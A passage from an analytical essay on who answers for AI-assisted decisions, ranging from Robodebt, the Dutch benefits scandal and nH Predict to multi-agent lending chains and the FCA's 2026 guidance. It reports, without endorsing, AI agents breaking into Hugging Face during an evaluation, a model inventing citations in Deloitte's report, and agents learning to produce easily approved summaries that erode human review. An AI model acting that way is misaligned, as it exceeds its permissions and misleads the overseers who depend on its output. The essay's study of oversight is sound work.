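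In a just culture, an organisation would delay judgement until investigators understood the whole system, which is roughly what protected the Therac-25 technicians. Nyilasy and colleagues also recommend training staff to attribute responsibility properly, including when to question or escalate an AI-supported decision. This could help an officer who blames himself for a fault in the model. However, an organisation's culture does not bind outsiders. Even if Uber had treated Vasquez as one part of a larger failure, a prosecutor could still have charged her.

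Process design can make it harder to give a machine a convenient but vague instruction. The bank could require the head of credit to approve specific rules for career breaks, payroll errors and attached documents, rather than a single target for defaults. She would then have to consider what she was asking for. Someone else should review her rules, since a quarter of participants cheated even with explicit rules.

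Better records are less certain to help, because they often cover the least powerful person in the most detail. Uber's cameras recorded where Vasquez looked each second, but not why managers had stopped putting a colleague in the car with her. The bank's evidence would be similarly one-sided if its software logged only how long the officer spent on each letter. With every refusal, the software should also record how many files he had that day, who set the limit and any request he had made for more time.

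## Which safeguards last when cost and speed targets tighten

A record of the officer's caseload protects him only if somebody acts when the caseload grows. Most of the bank's safeguards depend on choices that a manager can revisit when money is short, such as how many officers to employ and how long a file may wait. Other organisations have faced these choices, and some of their failures are well documented. The same four questions apply to each failure: was there a named owner, what did the culture reward, what did the process require, and which of these failed first?

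The two best-documented failures are Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both involved much simpler automation than current AI, so they are better evidence of how organisations behave under pressure than of how models fail.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt programme to recover supposed overpayments of the welfare benefits it paid. The government adopted the programme in 2015 as a budget measure. It relied on income averaging. Software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

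This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. To clear herself, she would have to find old payslips, which could date back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

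The legal check failed before the scheme began. A June 2014 minute describing the idea did not mention legislation as an obstacle. In November 2014 a second department, Social Services, received its own legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Law Society Journal reports that the later inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice at the time to the department building the scheme.

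The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes a rushed rollout, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers looking for savings. It also found dishonesty and collusion to keep the legal problem hidden. Both departments had a minister and a chief official who were formally responsible. But officials who delivered savings pleased their ministers, and for years nobody faced consequences for failing to ask whether the savings were lawful.

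Later checks helped individuals but did not stop the scheme. Averaging continued until 2019 despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against it, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People who won at the tribunal's first tier could escape their own debts, but that tier did not publish its decisions, so others with the same problem did not hear of them. In November 2019 the government conceded a case in the Federal Court, whose orders were public and binding, and the scheme soon collapsed.

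The Royal Commission's main recommendations included stronger accountability for senior officials, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The commission also wanted a body to monitor automated decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Such a body could have looked at the tribunal's decisions together and noticed that they all rejected the same method.

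### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded childcare benefits back from tens of thousands of parents. Under its all-or-nothing rule, a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a risk-scoring model helped choose which applications an official would examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully, including in the model, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

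The culture rewarded catching fraud. Politicians had demanded tougher enforcement after a much-publicised benefit fraud in 2013, and Amnesty describes pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of enforcement. The parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), found that ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts shared responsibility. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

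In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the agency, wrote a memo saying that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen did what advocates of organisational discipline hope a professional will do, but nobody above her was required to answer the memo, or to stop collecting money before answering it.

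Officials' freedom to set repayments in proportion to the mistake was the first safeguard to go. A reviewer could confirm that a parent had missed a payment of a few hundred euros, but under the all-or-nothing rule the family still lost the whole benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading of the law until October 2019.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The clearest recent dispute about a human check involves UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict for patients who need nursing care after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

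Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors to end their cover. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it did not cover his later care but denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

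Public discussion often mixes the lawsuit's allegations with official findings.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions | Alleged in the lawsuit, denied by the company, undecided |
| 90% of its denials are wrong | Alleged, from the share of appealed denials that were reversed |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days | Reported by the news site STAT |
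| Employees may have felt pressure to follow the software | Finding of a 2024 Senate staff report on several insurers |
| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth | Finding of the same Senate report |
| UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed denials of admission to nursing facilities | Finding of a government inspector general in June 2026 |

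The 90% figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it cannot be the tool's error rate. The complaint also alleges that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with 9,980 denials never re-examined. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. The 99.7% figure is an official finding, but it concerns admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is about ending care that has already begun.

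STAT's reporting is the most relevant to how a human check fails. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) says that the company first told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days and later narrowed this to 1%. The series' Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, says that employees who did not comply could lose their jobs. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. A 1% target allows ten extra days across all 50 patients. One patient who needs another 11 days would exceed it, unless somebody else left early. The case manager could still recommend more care for any patient, but not very often.

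In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about the inspector general's reports. All the insurers the subcommittee studied had insisted that a human made every final denial. The senators asked what the company had done since October 2025 to stop predictive technology from unduly influencing its clinicians.

The letter also gives a reason not to blame the tool alone. UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. But according to a company declaration quoted in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals. Something else must explain the gap, such as stricter criteria, different patients or pressure to cut costs.

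Appeals can be an excellent safeguard for the patients who make them, but they put little pressure on an insurer to improve its first decisions. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of the denials that private Medicare plans issued in 2023. Suppose a stay costs $10,000 and an appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. If 12 of 100 refused patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer spends $6,000 on appeals but avoids paying $880,000 for the other 88, which gives it a financial reason to keep refusing.

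The lawsuit continues on two contract-based claims, which the judge allowed because the insurer had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and to name the members of its internal AI Review Board. Even if the board was meant to be the tool's named owner, the patients needed a court order to find out who sat on it.

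No court has ruled on whether the tool made the decisions. As of September, the court had not certified a class, so the named plaintiffs could not yet represent other patients. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota told the parties to propose new ones (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

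### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

A smaller failure in 2025 involved the kind of review that organisations commission for assurance. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in the Federal Court case that had ended Robodebt.

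In October 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected report that disclosed its use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but readers of an assurance report rely on the care taken in preparing it, and false references are evidence that this care was missing.

The contract made Deloitte answerable for the report. Little is public about who checked it inside the firm or how much time they had, so blaming a deadline would be a guess. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors in the references before publication. Rudge could catch them because the report was public and he knew the field. If the department had kept the report for internal use, the errors might still be there.

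### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon disputes a March 2026 Financial Times report that it responded to a series of outages by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level colleagues. If the report is accurate, the requirement is a clear example of an organisation responding to failure by making someone responsible. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the email behind the report and includes the company's denial. On its corporate website, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

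*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the outages, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October. The deletion left people at the meeting with less to question, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the outages, since early drafts are often wrong.

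The reports of a broader "code safety reset" are better supported. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says that for 90 days engineers changing about 335 critical systems would have to document each change, pass automated checks and have two people review their work. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule. The reset and the denial are compatible because the reset covered changes to critical systems whether or not AI had helped to write them.

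This is process design, and one of the outages may explain why Amazon wanted it. On 5 March the company reportedly lost 6.3 million orders after the software let an engineer make a change and skip the required formal documentation and approval process. Amazon's cloud division had a comparable incident in December, when an engineer had broader permissions than expected. The division then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, according to The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*.

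A sign-off rule like the one in the original report could easily have failed under pressure. Suppose a senior engineer must sign off AI-assisted changes from eight colleagues, who each submit five a day. At 15 minutes a change, reading all 40 would take ten hours. Without extra time, the engineer would mostly have signed off changes that nobody had read.

### What gave way first

| Case | Named owner | What the culture rewarded | What the process required | What gave way first |
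|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and chief officials of two departments | Budget savings | A lawful basis for each debt | The legal check, before launch |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ministers and senior tax officials | Catching fraud and recovering money | An official's review of high-risk applications | Freedom to match the demand to the mistake |
| nH Predict | Unclear; the company has an AI Review Board | Stays close to the prediction, as reported | A human decision on every denial | Freedom to depart from the prediction, as alleged |
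| Deloitte | The firm, under its contract | Not known | Accurate references | Checking the references |
| Amazon, 5 March | A senior vice-president for the retail systems | Lean teams and fast work, as reported | Documentation and approval | The approval step |

In most of these cases, somebody senior was formally responsible throughout, even after the check had disappeared in practice. Keeping a job title costs nothing, so a manager who has to save money will instead cut legal advice, which can stop a project, and reviewers' discretion, which makes the work slower and more expensive.

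Culture was not a sufficient safeguard either. Palmen and some of naviHealth's employees kept to their professional standards and objected, but the organisation rewarded other behaviour. STAT reported that the company's own physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when colleagues argued that a patient needed more time.

These cases support process design less than they first appear to. Dutch officials reviewed the high-risk applications, and the American insurers required a human to make every denial, but both steps can continue long after they have stopped protecting anyone.

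### How designed checks erode

Somebody can always change a process, and a designed check usually erodes because a manager changes the rule, with a good reason each time. In the normalisation of deviance, by contrast, staff drift away from a rule that stays the same on paper. Repeated rule changes could cost the bank's rebuilt lending process much of its value in a year.

1. In February one of the two officers leaves. The head of credit raises the daily limit from 90 files to 160 until she can hire a replacement, and then the bank freezes hiring. The remaining officer has three minutes for each file instead of six.
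2. In May she lets urgent applications skip the second lender. If the officer and the model disagree about one of these, the model's answer stands. Brokers learn to mark applications as urgent, and by autumn a fifth of the disagreements skip the second lender.
3. In July the chief risk officer cuts the random sample of agreed refusals from 10% to 2%, because it rarely finds a mistake.
4. The software records all of this in a monthly report. The risk committee receives it and moves to the next item.

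Suppose 60 letters a month should reverse a refusal, and the officer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60% because he has less time. Suppose also that the second lender always decides correctly.

| Each month | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that should reverse a refusal | 60 | 60 |
| Officer disagrees with the model | 48 | 36 |
| Second lender sees the case and approves the loan | 48 | 28.8 |
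| Officer wrongly agrees with the model | 12 | 24 |
| Random sample finds the officer's mistake | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 10.8 | 30.7 |

Wrong refusals almost triple. Cutting the sample directly adds few of these, since at launch it would have let through only about one more a month. But the bank now finds less than half as many of the officer's mistakes as before, even though he makes twice as many, so a committee that did read the report might think his work had improved. Complaints would not correct this impression, because if one in 30 wrongly refused applicants complains, the bank would receive about one complaint a month.

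The planted files give a better warning. The officer sees about 60 with wrong scores in a quarter. He would miss about 12 of them at an 80% catch rate and about 24 at 60%. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it doesn't depend on how many real mistakes the bank finds. Somebody still has to look at the result, and the gaps in monitoring that the FCA described in October 2026 suggest that firms cannot assume this will happen.

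Requiring the chief risk officer to approve changes would have helped in February, but not in July, when she made the change herself to save her staff's time. The bank could also make every temporary change expire unless the board renews it, so that the limit returns to 90 files even if everyone forgets. It could compare each proposal with the process the board first tested, because each change looks small compared with the one before. After any change to caseloads or routing, the officers could repeat the test the board required before launch, using old applications.

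None of this prevents a board from knowingly accepting a weaker check. It would, however, have to do so repeatedly and on the record.

### A reviewer who could stop the clock

One of the best-known safeguards to withstand commercial pressure was a US drug review. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

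Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. But if the reviewer found the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days started again. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. The company contacted her and her superiors dozens of times, but her superiors supported her. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

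Kelsey was a named reviewer with professional training and managers who backed her, so advocates of all three approaches can cite her as an example. Her position in the process seems to have mattered most. Merrell could complain about her but could not set her caseload, cut her review time or change the 60-day rule. Each objection delayed the company's sales and did her little harm. The loan officer is in the opposite position. When he holds a file, his own queue grows, and the head of credit, who wants the queue cleared, also sets his workload.

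The rule also protected people from a danger Kelsey had not identified when she first objected. She did not have to prove thalidomide was harmful, because the company had to show it was safe. The bank's officer, by contrast, needs a reason to disagree with a score.

However, the safeguard did not cover trials, which did not need the agency's approval. Merrell had distributed samples to more than a thousand American doctors as part of its trials, and some children in the United States were born with defects as a result. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on trials and ended automatic approval. The comparison with AI is also limited, because Kelsey could spend months on one application and the officer has minutes.

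### The successes nobody investigates

Failures are a biased sample. A royal commission does not examine a department that took legal advice and dropped a bad scheme, and the department may have no reason to publicise the decision. Thalidomide is an exception only because the disaster happened in other countries, so people could see what Kelsey had prevented in the United States.

It is risky to judge a safeguard by how often it appears in failures, because a common safeguard can appear in most of them even if it works. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations have a named owner for their AI systems, and that having one cuts the risk of a serious failure from 4% to 2%. There will be 18 failures among those 900 and four among the other 100. Anyone who studied only the failures would find a named owner in 18 out of 22, or 82%, and might conclude that naming one is useless.

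Investigators also work backwards from a known disaster. Palmen's memo looks decisive now, but her superiors presumably received other warnings about problems that never happened. Inquiries may underrate culture, because written advice leaves better evidence than a conversation in which a colleague talked someone out of a bad idea.

The inspector general's reports on American insurers avoid part of this problem by comparing large insurers with smaller ones that had not caused a scandal. Researchers could do the same for AI-assisted decisions by choosing a group of lenders before anything goes wrong and recording their caseloads, thresholds and exceptions at launch and again two years later.

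## Who answers when AI agents and outside suppliers take part

Two years after launch, some of those lenders may no longer have a loan officer reading files. The three approaches were developed for decisions where a person approves a recommendation. But AI agents can gather information, act on it and write to the customer before anyone at the lender has looked at the case, and some of those agents may come from other companies.

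Suppose the bank replaces most of its rebuilt lending process with agents. The applicant who cared for her parent uploads her payslips and her letter. A document agent, which the bank built on another company's language model, sorts them and fills in a form. The form has no field for a letter about a career break, so the agent files the letter as "other correspondence" and leaves it out of the form. The supplier's model, running on the supplier's computers, scores the form. A refusal agent from a customer-service software company finds that the score is below the cut-off and emails her a refusal. The officer now supervises the agents and handles the exceptions they send him, but they don't send him her file.

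### The duty to explain and the means to explain

Four companies took part in that refusal, but the bank has to explain it. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot separates who had the legal duty from whether anyone can reconstruct the decision. EU law increasingly settles who has the duty, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to reconstruct the decision. Companies commonly log the inputs and outputs of an outside AI service, but not the model version, prompt, settings or thresholds that shaped a particular result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system the bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

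If the applicant complains, the bank will need records from several places.

| What the bank needs to know | Who may hold the record |
|---|---|
| What she uploaded | The bank |
| What the document agent passed on | The bank, if it logged the form and the files left out |
| Which version of the scoring model ran, and on what data | The scoring supplier |
| What instructions the refusal agent had | The customer-service software company |
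| Why the language model treated her letter as correspondence | Possibly nobody |

If each of the first four records existed for 90% of refusals, and gaps in one were unrelated to gaps in the others, all four would exist for only about 66% of refusals (0.9⁴). The bank would be unable to fully reconstruct about one refusal in three.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation logs its own agents but nobody can join the logs together. The report recommends shared identities for agents and a common log in which each firm cryptographically signs its own entries. A signature commits the firm to its version of events, though it does not prove that an action happened. All the firms would have to agree to this system, and a single bank may not have enough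 bargaining power to make the others join.

Even complete records may not identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues describe "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm. In the applicant's case, the document agent followed its form, the model scored the data it received and the refusal agent applied the cut-off. But good records would show who approved the form and who connected the three systems, and those people can be asked why nobody tested the systems together.

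### What the FCA told firms in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). These expectations leave responsibility where the Senior Managers regime already puts it. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls those risks need, in real time and under stress. The bank could hardly show this for a refusal agent whose instructions it had never seen.

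The FCA also warned suppliers that they may need its authorisation if their agents move money or arrange borrowing, even if they call themselves technology providers (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). A supplier that needs authorisation would answer directly to the regulator, but the bank's scoring supplier may not have to.

Customers may also use agents. The FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) says the regulator's advice to consumers includes approving each transaction or letting an agent act within preset limits. If the applicant's own agent had left out the letter, the bank could say the letter never arrived. Her complaint would then depend partly on whether the bank had asked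 for such a letter on its form.

### What courts have decided about chatbots and suppliers

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software tells customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page of the airline's website said he could not, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

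The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it hard for the bank to blame its refusal agent. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, whereas the applicant has only a refusal and cannot see that an agent left out her letter.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can be liable as well. Derek Mobley alleges discrimination, saying that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' "agent", a legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. According to the law firm Proskauer, she held that he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. She dismissed a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he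 had not sufficiently alleged that it finds employees for employers (JD Supra, *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024).

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let older applicants pursue the age claim together. In her latest ruling, in June 2026, she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims. One of them, which closely resembles the bank's problem, alleges that the software can screen people out using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. The rulings let the claims proceed, but no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

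On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider class claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the group. Workday adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

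The first argument could be a serious obstacle, because applicants cannot see which features an employer used. The second seems weak, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the feature. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If a court accepts that argument, a developer could be liable for an act it never told its agents to perform. The outcome would then depend on what the developer knew about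 the risk beforehand, which would narrow the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

### Oversight saturation and the signs of failing review

A bank might try to avoid such disputes by having the officer watch the agents. If the agents take 12 steps for each of 300 applications a day, he has 3,600 steps to check and 7.5 seconds for each. Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for when agents act faster and in greater volume than people can meaningfully review. Automation bias and rubber-stamping follow, and can continue for a long time before a serious error gets through.

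Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the skills it requires. Officers who rarely assess applications themselves will be less able to spot a bad refusal. The paper also describes a feedback loop. If a developer trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

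Their position paper draws on other people's research. They acknowledge the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, but reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. This reply is only partly convincing, because people can improve when they learn how their decisions turned out, as participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues seem to have done. But the bank's officer would rarely find out that a refusal was wrong.

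Mitchell and colleagues list several signs that review is failing. Each could also have an innocent explanation, so the bank would need a way to tell whether review is actually failing.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays constant | The officer has become faster | Plant errors and see whether he still catches them |
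| Complicated cases take no longer than simple ones | The software summarises them well | Ask him to reconstruct what happened in a few |
| He overrides the agents less often | The agents have improved | Have another lender reassess approved cases |
| He asks for less information, even when stakes are high | The files are more complete | Look for relevant documents he did not request |
| He misses planted errors | The errors were unusually hard | Give another officer the same cases with ample time |

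Suppose the officer spends an average of 90 seconds on each exception in January and 35 seconds in June, and approves 95% of them in both months. If he caught 16 of 20 planted errors in January and 17 of 20 in June, he has probably become more efficient. If he caught only seven in June, he has probably stopped examining the cases properly.

Reid and colleagues would set a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or wait for more reviewers. They also suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. A bank can reopen an application it has refused, but few wrongly refused applicants complain, so a refusal might be less reversible than it looks.

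### What the bank can assign in advance

Nobody can approve each step of a process that runs overnight, but the head of credit can still answer for the conditions under which it runs. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to explaining a failure by calling the system "autonomous". The word draws attention away from the people who chose the system's goals, set its permissions and authorised its use. Before the launch, the bank could assign four things.

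| What to assign | Example for the refusal agent | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Send refusals that comply with the lending policy | Tests of the whole chain, including letters |
| Limits | Never refuse an applicant who has an unread document | Software that blocks the refusal |
| Permissions | Read scores and send emails, but not change the cut-off | A separate login for each agent |
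| Stopping | The head of credit and the officer can each suspend it | A shutdown that works, and staff to take over |

The separate login matters because agents often share an account, which makes it impossible to tell from the log which agent acted or for whom. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. They also recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive cause afterwards. Named ownership is therefore most useful when every agent worked as intended but the combination failed.

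Stopping an agent can be difficult. If the refusal agent has started other agents to write and send emails, they may keep running unless the shutdown reaches them too. The law firm CMS also asks whether a firm can suspend an agent without disrupting its regulated services. If the bank has kept one officer who can handle 90 files a day, and 1,500 applications arrive during a five-day suspension, 1,050 of them would be left waiting. The head of credit would therefore have a strong reason not to stop the agent, even with the authority to do so.

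Assigning responsibility in advance also works best for narrow tasks. Reid and colleagues point out that risk assessors cannot list everything a general-purpose agent might do, so they often refuse to approve one. Organisations could instead review the agent's plans, or extend its duties gradually as they would an apprentice's. But unlike with an apprentice, an organisation cannot hold an AI answerable or impose sanctions on it.

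### What culture can still do

Professional duty gives the applicant little protection at two in the morning, when no professional is present, but it matters more among the people who build and supervise the chain. An engineer who notices that the form has no field for letters can decline to connect the refusal agent, and a complaints manager can ask why three people with career breaks complained in the same week.

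Those people need to know what a good lending decision looks like. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for humans, and Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to practise their work regularly without AI. If officers decided 15 of the 300 daily applications without AI, they would keep some of their skill, and the bank would have a sample to compare with the agents' decisions.

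A just culture also affects whether the bank can use the warning signs above. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for performance evaluation. An officer who expects this might leave files open to lengthen his recorded review times. The bank would learn more if a run of missed errors led to a break or retraining.

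Culture is weakest at the boundary between companies. An employee of the scoring supplier may discover that an update penalises career breaks, but know no one at the bank and have a commercial reason to keep quiet. Reid and colleagues note that companies keep many agent failures out of public view to protect their reputations. They would require firms that share a system to report incidents to one another, which would make reporting a contractual duty rather than a matter of goodwill.

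### What only records and permissions can do

Staff cannot stop a running agent through good intentions alone. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The bank's refusal agent could fail in the same way. If it loads its rules at midnight, and at ten the next morning the officer suspends refusals after career breaks, it will keep sending them for the rest of the day. To prevent this, the software has to check the agent's authority before every refusal.

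How agents pass on information also matters. In another of the report's examples, a chatbot asks a booking agent in ordinary prose to arrange a contractor's trip. The booking agent assumes that he is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had come on a form that required the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would have stopped at the empty fields. Reid and colleagues consider such forms one of the most effective controls.

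The bank's document agent lost the letter because its form had no field for it. A structured form prevents gaps only in the information its designers thought to request. The bank could add a required field that lists every uploaded document the form does not cover, and block any refusal until a person has dealt with the list. These changes would have sent the applicant's case to the officer.

Using a second AI system to check the refusals would be cheaper, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A second model that never receives the letter would also be no more able to detect that it is missing.

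### Whether the deploying firm's liability is enough

All this may seem unnecessary if the law simply makes the bank pay. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, takes a similar position in the Workday dispute, arguing that it is wrong to blame a vendor that has implemented the employer's own policies until AI systems hire people without human involvement or control. Employers configure the tools in their own ways, and their recruiters use them differently.

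One advantage of this approach is that an applicant can complain to the company she dealt with without finding out who supplied its software. Another is that the bank chose the agents and can negotiate compensation from its suppliers. Some legislators have moved in this direction. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use their reliance on automated technology as a defence to a discrimination claim.

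However, the bank's liability gives the supplier a reason to fix its model only if the bank can pass on the cost. Suppose 40 lenders use the same scoring model, a fault in it costs each of them £10,000 a year in complaints, and a repair would cost £200,000. Together they lose £400,000 a year, so the repair is worthwhile. But no single lender would pay for it, and a small one may be unable to make the supplier pay. The lenders could switch suppliers if they knew the model was at fault.

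Liability also depends on someone being able to prove a wrong, and the applicant does not know that her letter went unread. Constellation's argument is also weaker for agents, because the refusal agent acts without a person, although the bank still controls its settings. Making the bank liable is a sensible default because the applicant then does not have to search through four companies, but the bank needs a contractual right to its suppliers' records. It could test that right before the launch by running an old application through the whole chain and asking each company to produce its part of the record within a week.
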